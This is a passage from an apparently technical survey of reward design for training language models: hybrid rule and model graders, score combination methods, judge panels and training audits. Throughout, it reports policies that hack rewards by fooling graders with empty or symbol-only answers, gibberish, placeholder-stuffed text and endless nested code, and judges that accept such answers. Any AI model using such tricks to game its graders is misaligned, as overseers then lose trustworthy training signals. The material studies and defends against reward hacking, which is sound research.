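Fine-tuning made the 1.5B model easier to fool on average, but the probe results don't fully explain the collapse. The fine-tuned model accepted lone symbols 29.5% of the time, compared with 23.6% for the untrained model, and gibberish 10.6% of the time, compared with 20.8%. A policy could therefore have exploited the untrained model with the same two tricks. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was not strong enough to find the untrained model's weaknesses. Chance may also have played a part, since Li and colleagues saw identical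 set-ups collapse in some runs and not in others.

Different prompts may also partly explain why Qwen2.5-72B did so much better here than in Zhao and colleagues' tests. In their accuracy tests, Huang and colleagues showed the question to graders trained for checking but not to untrained ones such as Qwen2.5-72B, and leaving out the question can reduce false positives on mathematics.

The two xVerify graders are discriminative, and Huang and colleagues give two reasons why this might make them more robust. The graders write no chain of reasoning for a deceptive answer to derail, and training on verdicts alone may teach them to ignore irrelevant text. The first reason can't be sufficient, because many of the judges that accepted blank answers in Zhao and colleagues' tests also gave one-word verdicts. Since both robust graders come from the same family, their training data may matter as much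 as their format.

The researchers also repeated the training with xVerify-3B-Ia as the second grader. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward according to GPT-4o throughout, and the policy's AIME 2024 score reached 21.7 at step 550, slightly above the best result with the other hybrids. This result is encouraging because the grader was tested against a policy that was learning. But it comes from one run, which ended only about 100 steps after the point where the fine-tuned grader had failed. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with planted biases, two of the six exploits began after step 450.

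### A smaller second grader

*TinyV* describes a grader for the same purpose that needs less compute. The grader is Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned to output only "True" or "False" on 159,000 examples split equally between correct and incorrect answers. As in the previous design, the model checks an answer only after a rule has rejected it.

According to the paper, the rule's false negatives matter most early in training, when the rule marked every answer wrong for half of the questions. Stronger language models did so for only 35%. GRPO learns nothing from a question when every answer to it is marked wrong, so the rule's errors wasted about one question in seven, and these tended to be the hard ones.

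Repairing these errors gave Qwen2.5-7B the modest average gain mentioned earlier. Nearly all of it came from one benchmark, HardVerify-Math, which the researchers built from questions whose answers are hard for rules to check.

| Benchmark | Rule alone | Rule, then small model |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64 | 68.68 |
| MATH | 72.40 | 73.40 |
| AMC | 44.58 | 43.37 |
| Olympiad | 31.65 | 32.40 |

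The average gain on the other three benchmarks was 0.18 points. The true gain may be larger, because the researchers marked those three with the same kind of rule, which would have rejected some correct answers there too. They marked HardVerify-Math with language models. A second policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved more evenly, by 6.4 points on HardVerify-Math and an average of 1.6 on the other three.

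The main text of *TinyV* doesn't report how often the small model accepts wrong answers, or whether it was tested with symbols, gibberish or fake verdicts. A system that accepts an answer when either the rules or the model accepts it can't correct the model's wrong acceptances. The model's training data contained ordinary wrong answers and correct answers in unusual formats, which teach a grader to be flexible but not necessarily to recognise an answer with no content. The model may be as robust as xVerify, since it also gives only a verdict, but the published gains don't establish that. Gupta and Joshi find the same gap across the field, where researchers have tested most remedies against only one kind of error.

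### Requiring every check to pass

Requiring both the rule and the model to accept an answer suits tasks where a program can check only part of what the user wants. If a user asks for the title of a blog post inside double angle brackets, a script can confirm that the brackets are there, but it would also accept the word "title" between them instead of an actual title.

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, dealt with this problem in training models to follow instructions. They began with two kinds of check. Scripts tested things such as length, format and required words, and a language model marked criteria such as style and coherence. An answer had to pass all of them. They then added an intent check, in which a language model sees the instruction without the requirements that scripts can test and decides whether the response does what the user wanted. The full reward is

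reward = 1 if every script, every criterion and the intent check accept, and 0 otherwise

The intent check was necessary because policies had learned to satisfy the other checks without doing the task. One prompt included a passage about sport in Plymouth, asked which basketball team is based there, and required at least two placeholders in square brackets. The policy wrote two sentences full of bracketed words such as "author", "team" and "city", but never named the team, the Plymouth Raiders. Another policy had to classify a restaurant review as positive or negative, using capital letters and some italics. It wrote a line of meaningless text in capitals with the required italics.

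To measure such behaviour, Guo and colleagues wrote a separate set of trap instructions and programs that detect copied placeholders, dummy lists, pointless repetition and copied section markers. The hack rate is the share of trap instructions on which the response contains at least one of these tricks. They never used the programs as a reward, because a policy could then have learned to avoid detection.

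Training with scripts alone drove the hack rate as high as 65.7%. Adding the criteria lowered it only slightly, so a second check helps little if it also looks at individual requirements rather than the whole task. Guo and colleagues report that the intent check reduced the hack rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. It is unclear whether 14.5% describes the model before training or a version trained without the intent check, but either way 7.6% is far below the peak under scripts alone. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent the hacking.

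The remaining 7.6% covers only the four tricks that the programs recognise. The programs would not catch a policy that had learned to write smooth but useless text, which is what one would expect it to learn from a language-model judge.

IFEval, a standard benchmark that uses scripts to test whether models follow instructions, gave the worse version of the method a higher score. The full method raised Qwen2.5-7B from 72.6% to 83.7%, while training without the intent check produced a score of 90.0% and a high hack rate. The intent check apparently lowered the score by several points on IFEval, which rewards the same shortcuts as the training scripts.

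The judge's size had less effect on hacking than on overall quality. A judge with 7 billion parameters reduced the hack rate almost as much as one with 32 billion, but the policy's average score on 12 tests of general ability fell from 67.0 to 64.7 with the smaller judge and rose slightly with the larger one. Replacing the judge's checklist of specific questions with a single question lowered the IFEval score by more than four points.

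### Dividing the work between rules and a model

The formulas above assume that the rule and the model each judge the whole answer. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each the checks it does best. Its benchmark tests AI agents on a simulated phone with apps such as email, messages and shopping. For each task, people wrote a reference list of the actions that complete it, including only actions that change something, such as sending an email.

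The grader first checks that the agent used the right tools the right number of times. It then tries to match each reference action with one of the agent's. Exact rules compare details, such as which email the agent replied to, and check the order and timing of actions. A language model, Llama 3.3-70B, judges only flexible content, such as the wording of a message. The attempt fails if any part of any action fails.

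The researchers compared this grader with the same language model judging everything at once, on 450 attempts that people had labelled.

| Grader | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Rules and language model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Recall rose along with precision here, even though requiring more checks to pass would normally lower it. The language model made fewer mistakes because it no longer had to track a long series of actions and only had to judge whether two messages meant the same thing.

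The exact rules also produce false negatives. They accept only one set of actions, so an agent that sends a message through a different app from the one in the reference fails, even if the message arrives. To limit this, the task writers had to state the user's preferences precisely.

When Froger and colleagues used the grader as a reward in reinforcement learning, an agent exploited a weakness in it on search tasks, such as finding the city where most of the user's friends live. The only action that counts in these tasks is the final message to the user. The agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated code, with nested conditions that never produced an answer, and the language model accepted it.

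In search tasks, the exact rules could check little more than whether the agent had sent one message with the right tool, so the verdict depended on the language model alone. A design that requires both checks to accept is therefore only as strong as the check that still has something to test. If the question had a short answer, such as the name of a city, a rule could have looked for that name in the message, although a message listing every city would also have passed.

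The researchers instead gave the language model an additional, task-independent question about the message's style. They report that this stopped the exploit and prevented further hacking, but give no figures. Since the new check is also a model's judgement, an agent that is stronger or trained for longer might find a way around it. The 450 labelled attempts did not reveal the original weakness because they came from agents that had not trained against the grader.

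### What each design costs

The order of the checks affects how much compute grading takes, even when it does not affect the verdict. If the rule runs first, a design that accepts an answer when either check does needs the model only for answers the rule rejects. A design that requires both checks to accept needs the model only for answers the rule accepts. With the invented rates from earlier and one good answer in five, the rule accepts 180 of 1,000 answers, so the either-accepts design calls the model 820 times and the both-must-accept design calls it 180 times. As the policy improves, the rule accepts more answers, so the either-accepts design makes fewer model calls and the both-must-accept design makes more.

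For the either-accepts design, Huang and colleagues report 25.7% more training time with a small model that reasons before its verdict, while *TinyV* reports 6% more with one that outputs a single word. *TinyV* also describes a version that reasoned first, which was rejected as too slow. A discriminative grader may therefore be both faster and safer. For their both-must-accept design, Guo and colleagues used eight extra GPUs to run the judges, as many as they used to train the 7-billion-parameter policy. Mahmoud and colleagues note that such expense is partly why weak graders remain common in training with rubrics.

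Requiring every check to pass also rejects some good answers, and adding checks rejects more. If ten independent checks each reject 5% of good answers, together they reject about 40%. The policy may then receive no reward on demanding instructions. Guo and colleagues discarded 10,772 instructions because none of the eight trial responses to each had passed, leaving 7,324 for further filtering. Some of the discarded instructions were probably too hard or contradictory, but others may have had a faulty check. When the researchers skipped this filtering step, the IFEval score fell from 83.7% to 79.1%.

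The choice therefore depends on which error the rule makes. If it rejects correct answers in unfamiliar formats, as in mathematics, a model can recheck the rejected answers and recover the correct ones, but the designer has to show that the model resists empty and deceptive answers. If the rule accepts work that only looks complete, as with formatting scripts, or if a false positive would be especially harmful, work should pass only if both the rule and the model accept it. Ding and colleagues' survey of AI research systems describes graders that use several layers of defence to keep false positives low when training on long proofs.

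A designer could also use a simple rule to screen out answers that can't be right, and have the model recheck only the rest. If the reference answer is a number, for example, the screen could require the answer to be short and contain a digit. That would block "{", "Correct" and a thousand characters of gibberish. Huang and colleagues did not test such a screen, and it would bring back some of the errors the model was added to fix, such as rejecting a correct answer written as "one half".

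## Combining scores from rules and models

A rule that only accepts or rejects can't show which of two failed attempts came closer, and GRPO learns nothing when every answer in a group gets the same mark. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance of this happening in a group of G answers is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If each answer has a 5% chance of being correct, all eight answers to a question will be wrong about 66% of the time. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B failed every attempt on 45.6% of questions in the MATH training set and on 82.9% in a harder set, DAPO-MATH. After one pass through the training data, the shares were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

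Neural scores are continuous and rarely tie, so they nearly always rank the answers. But they do so even when all the answers are poor, and the policy can learn to raise its score without improving its answers. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on problems with hard-to-check answers, using only the score from AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. The average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to zero by step 150.

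### Why a weighted sum fails

The obvious way to use both signals is to add them:

reward = w × rule + (1 − w) × score

where the rule gives 1 or 0. A rejected answer then outranks an accepted one whenever its neural score is higher by more than w/(1 − w). That threshold is 1 if the two signals have equal weight and 9 if the rule has a weight of 0.9. The table uses invented scores.

| Answer | Rule | Neural score | Sum with w = 0.5 | Sum with w = 0.9 |
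|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepts | 5 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| B | Accepts | 3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| C | Rejects | 7 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| D | Rejects | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, C gets the highest reward even though it is wrong. A weight of 0.9 restores the correct order, but only until the policy learns to write wrong answers that score 20, which would earn a reward of 2.0. Scores rose above 20 in the run that collapsed.

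Tao and colleagues tried rule weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The trained policies averaged 55.9 to 58.7 on four benchmarks with easy-to-check answers and scored 60.2 to 61.4 on HardVerify-Math, whose answers rules often misjudge. Training with the rule alone gave 58.3 and 61.0, so adding the reward model this way gained almost nothing. Wrong ordering may not fully explain this, because the weight of 0.9, which should cause the fewest ordering errors, gave the lowest score on the easy-to-check benchmarks.

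### Ranking answers within their own group

Another option is to use the neural score only to rank answers that received the same verdict from the rule-based check. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes an early version, in which correct answers always earn more than incorrect ones and a reward model ranks the answers within each set. The training used only questions that the model had answered correctly two to five times out of eight, so few questions should have produced only incorrect answers, at least at first.

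Tao and colleagues' method, HERO, deliberately includes those groups. It first splits the answers to a question into those the rule accepts and those it rejects. Within each set, it rescales the neural scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

u = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

It then converts u into a reward within a narrow band:

Rejected answers: −α + 2αu

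Accepted answers: (1 − β) + 2βu

For easy-to-check problems, α and β are both 0.05, so rejected answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted answers earn between 0.95 and 1.05. The four answers in the table would earn 1.05, 0.95, 0.05 and −0.05. C's reward stays below B's no matter how high C's neural score is. For harder or mixed problems, the researchers widened the bands by raising α and β to 0.1.

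The last step gives more weight to questions on which the neural scores vary more:

weight = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + exp(−k(σ − σ̄)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores for this question, σ̄ is its running average over training, and k sets how sharply the weight rises. The idea is that the model learns more from a question when the answers differ in quality. But scores also vary when a few answers get inflated scores by exploiting the grader, and the formula can't distinguish the two cases.

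The paper multiplies the reward by this weight, which would have no effect in standard GRPO because standardising the rewards cancels the weight. The weight therefore has to apply to the advantage, which fits the paper's name for the step, "advantage reweighting". Adding this step raised the average score on easy-to-check benchmarks from 60.8 to 62.0 and the HardVerify-Math score from 69.4 to 73.2.

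### HERO's results

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 problems at a time. They tested it on the four easy-to-check benchmarks and on two hard-to-check ones, for which GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 on the easy-to-check benchmarks and 47.1 on the hard-to-check ones.

| Grader in training | Easy training set, easy tests | Easy training set, hard tests | Hard training set, easy tests | Hard training set, hard tests |
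|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 58.3 | 57.1 | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| General-Verifier | 58.6 | 58.4 | 53.8 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 58.1 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 54.5 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

HERO did best in every column, but its lead was small where rules are weakest. After training on hard-to-check problems, it scored 56.5 on the hard tests, against 54.0 and 54.5 for the two model-based graders. The policy gave one answer to each of about 1,000 questions, so a gap of two points could be due to chance. HERO's 9.2-point lead over the rule alone after training on easy-to-check problems is much more convincing. HERO therefore helped most when the rule could reliably mark the training problems.

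The "hard-to-check" training set may also contain problems that were hard to solve rather than hard to check. Tao and colleagues generated solutions and kept the problems for which the rule rejected the generated answers, some of which were probably wrong.

Using a reward model with 72 billion parameters instead of 7 billion made little difference. It raised the easy average to 62.8 but lowered the HardVerify-Math score to 71.4.

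### When the rule rejects every answer

HERO guarantees that no answer the rule rejects can outrank one it accepts. If the rule rejects every answer in a group, this guarantee has no effect, and the neural score alone determines which answers training reinforces.

The narrow band does not limit the damage either. If the rule rejects all four answers in the earlier example, their rewards lie between −0.05 and 0.05, but standardising scales them up to the usual size.

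| Answer | Neural score | Advantage when the rule accepts A and B | Advantage when the rule rejects all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +1.09 | +0.45 |
| B | 3 | +0.90 | −0.45 |
| C | 7 | −0.90 | +1.34 |
| D | 1 | −1.09 | −1.34 |

A band of 0.01 would give the same last column. Other questions provide some protection, because an answer that uses the trick and fails the rule scores lower than any answer in its group that passes. This works only if the policy solves enough questions on which it also tries the trick.

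Tao and colleagues found that ranking the rejected answers contributed more to HERO's gains than ranking the accepted ones, so much of the benefit comes from the least protected part of the method. They also checked how well the reward model separates answers that the rule accepts from those it rejects. In the median group, it scored an accepted answer above a rejected one 92% of the time, but in 13.7% of groups it did at best slightly better than guessing. This test needs groups with both kinds of answer, so it can't show how well the reward model ranks answers when the rule rejects all of them.

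### When the rule is wrong

If the rule rejects a correct answer, HERO places it below every accepted answer, and the reward model can help only by ranking it above other rejected ones. Such rejections could be common, since three rule-based checkers recognised between 10.1% and 68.4% of the correct answers in a set of 750 answers to HardVerify-Math questions. If the rule accepts a wrong answer, HERO gives it at least 0.95 (with the narrow band), however low the reward model's score.

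Multiplying the two signals gives the neural part more power over false positives. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, used

reward = rule × D

where D is a second model's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the answer. This second model, the discriminator, trains alongside the policy on human examples, so it can adapt when the policy's style changes. A rejected answer earns nothing, while an accepted one that looks unlike human work earns very little.

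The researchers tested this on a number puzzle whose rule they had deliberately made exploitable. Training with the rule alone produced a policy that exploited the flaw. With the discriminator, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60% and the policy cheated little. In a separate bug-fixing test, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the fixes stayed about as small as human ones, whereas the rule alone encouraged the policy to rewrite whole programs.

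The method needs human examples, and it doesn't help when every answer fails, because all the rewards are then zero. It also fails when the only accepted answer is a cheat. Even if the discriminator's score, D, is only 0.05, the cheat gets a higher reward than the other answers, which get zero, and standardising the rewards turns that small difference into a large advantage. The discriminator can steer the policy away from cheating only if an honest answer in the same group is also accepted.

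### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

VeriGate, a method by Agrawal and colleagues, uses a neural process reward model only when the rule rejects every answer in a group, because GRPO alone would provide no training signal there. If the rule accepts some answers and rejects others, training uses ordinary GRPO. If it accepts them all, the policy has nothing to learn from the question.

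For step j of an answer, VeriGate adds up the scores of that step and all later ones, much as *DeepSeekMath* did:

c_j = r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_last

It then compares each total with those of all the steps in the group:

advantage = (c_j − mean of c) / standard deviation of c

A good opening therefore gets more credit when a good continuation follows it. The researchers prove that adding a constant to every total, or multiplying every total by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged, so a habit that inflates every answer's total equally isn't rewarded. But when a policy starts to learn a trick, usually only some of its answers contain it, and those answers still gain an advantage.

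Adding scores also favours answers with more steps. Suppose one answer has three steps, another has six, and every step scores 0.5. From the first step onward, the scores add up to 1.5 for the shorter answer and 3.0 for the longer one, which gives their first steps advantages of 0 and +1.84, even though the steps are equally good. This preference for longer answers makes VeriGate more vulnerable to padding, but less vulnerable to the one-line answers that a Qwen step grader gave perfect scores in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment.

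Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH with eight answers per question. They compared VeriGate with a simpler reward, the product of an answer's step scores. They tested each reward on all groups of answers and on only the groups in which every answer fails.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 71.11 | 39.80 | 15.10 |
| Product of step scores, always | 31.16 | 14.20 | 3.61 |
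| Product of step scores, only when all fail | 71.00 | 39.60 | 25.30 |
| VeriGate's step advantages, always | 67.70 | 34.00 | 7.23 |
| VeriGate | 72.10 | 41.60 | 27.71 |

Using only the product of step scores as the reward gave a GSM8K score of 31.16, compared with 71.11 for the rule alone. Restricting the same step scores to failed groups raised the result to 71.00. Mixing the rule's verdict into every step score, at various weights, gave no consistent improvement, which agrees with HERO's results for weighted sums. VeriGate's gain over the rule alone averaged 3.0 points across six benchmarks, and more than two-thirds of that came from AMC.

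The collapse did not occur in every setting. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.00 on GSM8K when trained with the product of step scores and 92.33 when trained with the rule. Size may not explain why the larger model avoided collapse, because the researchers trained all of the small model's weights but only a small set of weights added to the larger one. The small model also avoided collapse when it trained only on the 2,969 questions it had consistently failed, and it then scored 64.52 on GSM8K.

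The researchers also checked for reward hacking on those difficult questions by scoring the trained policies with Math-Shepherd, another step-level grader that they had not used in training.

| Reward in training | Score from the training grader | Score from Math-Shepherd | Reward from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 0.016 |

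The product had evidently taught the policy to get high scores from one particular grader. VeriGate had much less of this effect, but neither policy solved more than about 2% of the problems. The higher Math-Shepherd score may reflect better reasoning, or just a style that both step graders score highly.

### Requiring a proof of the majority answer

HERO and VeriGate both need a reference answer for the rule to check against, but *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does not. The policy writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. Other models then try to prove in Lean that the candidate is correct. If they succeed, every answer that matches the candidate gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0.

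In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to find the maximum of xy(72 − 3x − 4y), where x and y are positive and 3x + 4y is less than 72, and the candidate answer is 1,152. One model translates the problem and the candidate answer into a formal statement that the least upper bound of the expression is 1,152. A second model checks that the statement matches the problem, and a third searches for a proof, which Lean checks.

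If no proof appears, the candidate may be wrong, or the proof may just be hard to find. Rewarding the majority anyway would reinforce shared mistakes. Chen and colleagues instead use a fallback that slightly penalises the majority and ranks the other answers by how many of the minority agree with them. If a is the majority's share of the group, the rewards are

Majority answers: −ca + ca²

Other answers: a(z − z̄) + ca²

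where z is the share of the other minority answers that agree with this one, z̄ is the average of z, and c is 0.01.

Suppose four answers are 12, three are 15 and one is 20, and the search finds no proof for any of them. The advantages are then about −0.02 for 12, +0.84 for 15 and −2.42 for 20. Training moves the policy towards 15, which is also unproved, and this is a mistake if 12 was correct and the search failed to prove it. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, the fallback applied to 47.0% of groups at the start of training and 29.3% at step 400.

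The trained models did about as well as models trained with reference answers. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.9 over nine benchmarks with either method, compared with 41.6 when a language-model judge supplied the reward. It averaged 43.2 when a failed proof earned no reward, so the fallback added only 0.7 points for this model, compared with 1.9 for a smaller Qwen model and 1.2 for a Llama model.

Rewarding the unproved majority gave Qwen2.5-7B an average of 34.2 and zero on AIME problems, while plain majority voting averaged 41.4. Chen and colleagues present the first reward as worse, but by the paper's own formula the two are identical, since the majority earns 1 whether or not a proof exists. The gap of more than seven points must come from chance or some other difference between the runs, so smaller gaps in the same comparison should be treated with caution.

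### The weak point in translation

Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement. In the example above, suppose the translator left out the condition that x and y are positive. The expression would have no upper bound, and Lean's mathematical library defines the least upper bound of such a set of real numbers as 0. Lean would then accept a proof that the answer is 0, although the correct answer is 1,152.

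Errors of this kind seem fairly common. Of the training-set answers that the whole pipeline accepted, 84.5% were correct, compared with 75.9% of those that the language-model judge accepted. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to translation and to the model that checks it. On two outside benchmarks, about a fifth of the translations that this model approved were unfaithful.

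They argue that a failed translation is harmless because it leads to the fallback instead of a false reward. That is true if the translator produces nothing usable, but a plausible statement of the wrong problem can still lead to a false reward. More proof attempts don't help with this. Going from one attempt to 16 raised the share of correct answers that the pipeline recognised from about 30% to nearly 90%, but precision stayed near 85%.

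The pipeline is also slow. Early in training, it added about 200 seconds to a 100-second step, compared with 80 seconds for the judge. Stored results reduce the added time as answers recur.

### What the neural part may decide

All of these methods combine a rule with a neural model, but they give the model very different powers.

| Design | What the neural part decides | What researchers tested |
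|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Any ranking, if its score is high enough | Accuracy |
| HERO | The order among accepted answers and among rejected ones | Accuracy |
| VeriGate | Which steps to reinforce when every answer fails | Accuracy, and exploitation of the step grader |
| Rule × discriminator | How much an accepted answer earns | Accuracy, and a deliberately flawed rule |
| JURY-RL | Which answer to try to prove, and how to state it formally | Accuracy, and errors in the proof pipeline |

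Only Damani and colleagues planted a flaw for the policy to exploit, and they put it in the rule. Agrawal and colleagues measured how far policies exploited an ordinary step grader. This evidence is useful but covers only the tricks those policies found. The evidence for HERO and JURY-RL is mainly benchmark scores. Tao and colleagues showed that their reward model is easy to exploit when used alone, and they warn that a policy may still exploit the model's remaining biases under HERO.

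The missing test matters most for difficult questions, the only kind on which Lyu and colleagues' policies exploited empty answers. In HERO and VeriGate, the neural score is decisive on the same kind of question. Under either method, an empty or padded answer can't outscore a correct one, but it can outscore seven real attempts that failed if the neural model rates it highly.

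## Panels of graders and audits against a trusted check

When a rule rejects every answer to a question, HERO and VeriGate leave the decision to one neural model. Asking several models can help, but only if they make mistakes on different answers. If nine models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if all nine are wrong about the same answers, the majority is no more accurate than a single model.

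### How many votes a panel is worth

The effective number of votes measures where a panel lies between those two extremes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The formula, which comes from survey sampling, gives the number of independent votes that would reduce random variation as much as averaging the panel's n correlated votes does. That number is n when r is 0 and falls to 1 when r is 1. For any r above 0, it cannot exceed 1/r, however many judges join the panel.

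In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found r by recording a 1 for each item a judge got wrong and a 0 for each it got right, then averaging the Pearson correlation between these records over all 36 pairs of judges. The nine judges came from seven companies and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers, r was 0.44, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or 1.99 votes.

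The other three datasets test how well judges understand short texts, for example whether they can tell if one sentence follows from another. Each item has labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
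| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge did about as well as the panel on MNLI and better on the rest, but identifying that judge requires labelled answers. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

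Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, compared with about 0.44 for judges from the same company. Claude and Gemini had the most strongly correlated errors, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation.

Other panels have done somewhat better. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent votes on RewardBench. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product data with 21 judge configurations, which were worth only about 2.6 independent votes but together outperformed every individual judge. A panel can therefore be worth using, but agreement among ten judges is weaker evidence than ten independent votes would be.

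Researchers found the same limit in reward models before panels of prompted judges became common. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, combined the scores of several reward models. The combination outperformed single models, especially when the models in it had been pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. Reward hacking remained because all the models made similar errors.

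### Separating quality from shared bias

If judges share a preference for long answers, averaging their scores preserves it. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such preferences without knowing the correct scores. They assumed that each judge's score reflects both the answer's true quality and hidden factors, such as length, that influence several judges at once.

For scores on a scale, the method starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. It splits this matrix into two parts:

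inverse covariance = S − L

S has few non-zero entries off its diagonal, and these represent direct links between particular judges. L has low rank, so a few hidden factors can explain it. The method treats the strongest factor in L as quality and gives more weight to the judges that follow it most closely. A second version, for verdicts such as yes or no, divides the judges into three groups and uses the pattern of agreement among all three to separate quality from bias.

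The method's weakness is its assumption that quality is the strongest shared influence on the judges' scores. If all the judges respond more to length than to quality, the method may treat length as quality. The researchers suggest using a small set of human ratings when this seems likely.

They tested panels of 11 to 20 models with up to 14 billion parameters. On UltraFeedback, a set of rated chatbot answers, the method's average error was 26.8% lower than with majority voting, but only 9% lower than with simple averaging. The method could also combine neural judges with rule-based ones. The researchers had GPT-4o write 30 small scoring programs, and on another dataset, adding eight of these to the panel gave the lowest error.

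The results on empty answers were mixed. Switching from majority voting to CARE cut the panel's acceptance of "Thought process:" from 67% to zero, but its acceptance of a blank answer fell only from 64% to 43%. Under CARE, four of the six stock answers still passed at least 37% of the time. For blank answers, a one-line program that rejects them would work better than any weighting of judges that accept them.

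Kohli is more pessimistic about weighting. Established methods for combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and independent judges, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse on another. Kohli did not test CARE, and the two studies used different judges and tasks, so their results don't show how much improved weighting can achieve.

### Training against a panel

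The correlations above describe ordinary answers, but a policy in training may find answers that fool all the judges, even if it trains against only one. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. The model then judged its own answers without a reference answer, and training favoured the ones it accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy did not improve.

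Zhou then gave the answers to judges from two other families. The table shows how often each judge accepted a wrong answer in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| All three must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Correlated errors among the judges explain only part of the panel's failure. If the judges had erred independently, 47% of the wrong answers would still have passed (the product of their three final acceptance rates). The larger problem was that each judge accepted most wrong answers, and training against one judge made the other two worse as well. Training directly against the three-judge panel did not solve the problem.

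A change in procedure worked much better than more judges. When the prompt told the judge to solve the problem and compare answers, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%. A judge that accepts only exact matches with its own independent answer can be fooled only when it makes the same mistake as the policy, so

false positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy at solving the problems

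This judge could solve about 93% of the problems, which sets a limit of 7%. The method is unlikely to help on problems the judge can't solve, or on essays, which have no single answer to match.

### How an audit works

An audit compares the working grader with a trusted check on the policy's current answers. The auditor draws a random sample, scores it with both, and repeats this during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes an audit every 20 training steps, with a stronger judge from another model family as the trusted check.

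The warning sign is a growing gap between the two scores, especially if the trusted score falls while the working grader's score rises. *Rubric Dropout* ignores the size of the gap at any one time because one judge may be stricter than the other, and a constant difference in strictness can't make the gap grow. But if the trusted judge scores long answers lower, its score may fall as answers get longer, even if they also get better. Someone should therefore read the answers on which the two graders disagree.

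The overall gap can also hide a bad grader. For a pass/fail grader,

gap = share of wrong answers × false positive rate − share of right answers × false negative rate

When Zhou let the policy reason before answering, its initial accuracy was about 84% and the gap after training was only 8.6 percentage points. But the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers. An audit should therefore report the share of wrong answers the judge accepts as well as the gap.

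The sample must be large enough to catch a new exploit early. If 2% of the policy's answers use the exploit, a random sample of 50 answers will miss it 36% of the time, and a sample of 200 about 2% of the time.

When there are only enough resources to run a trusted check on some answers, it helps to choose those that influence training most. If only one of 16 answers in a group passes, GRPO gives it a very large advantage, so a false positive does the most harm in such a group. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the groups with the fewest passing answers first and gave any cheat they caught a lower reward than an honest failure. On programming tasks where about a quarter of the answers were cheats at the start, this reduced the share to near zero within about ten steps. With checks on randomly chosen groups under the same budget rule, 36% to 52% of answers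 were cheats late in training.

The auditor also tests the working grader with controls, submitting a blank, several symbols and several stock openings as answers to real questions. Every acceptance is a false positive, so this test needs no trusted check. The auditor should try many strings, because a grader may reject "Thought process:" but accept "{", and should repeat the test whenever the grader, its prompt or the type of question changes. The controls should also include correct answers in unusual formats, because otherwise a grader that rejects everything would pass.

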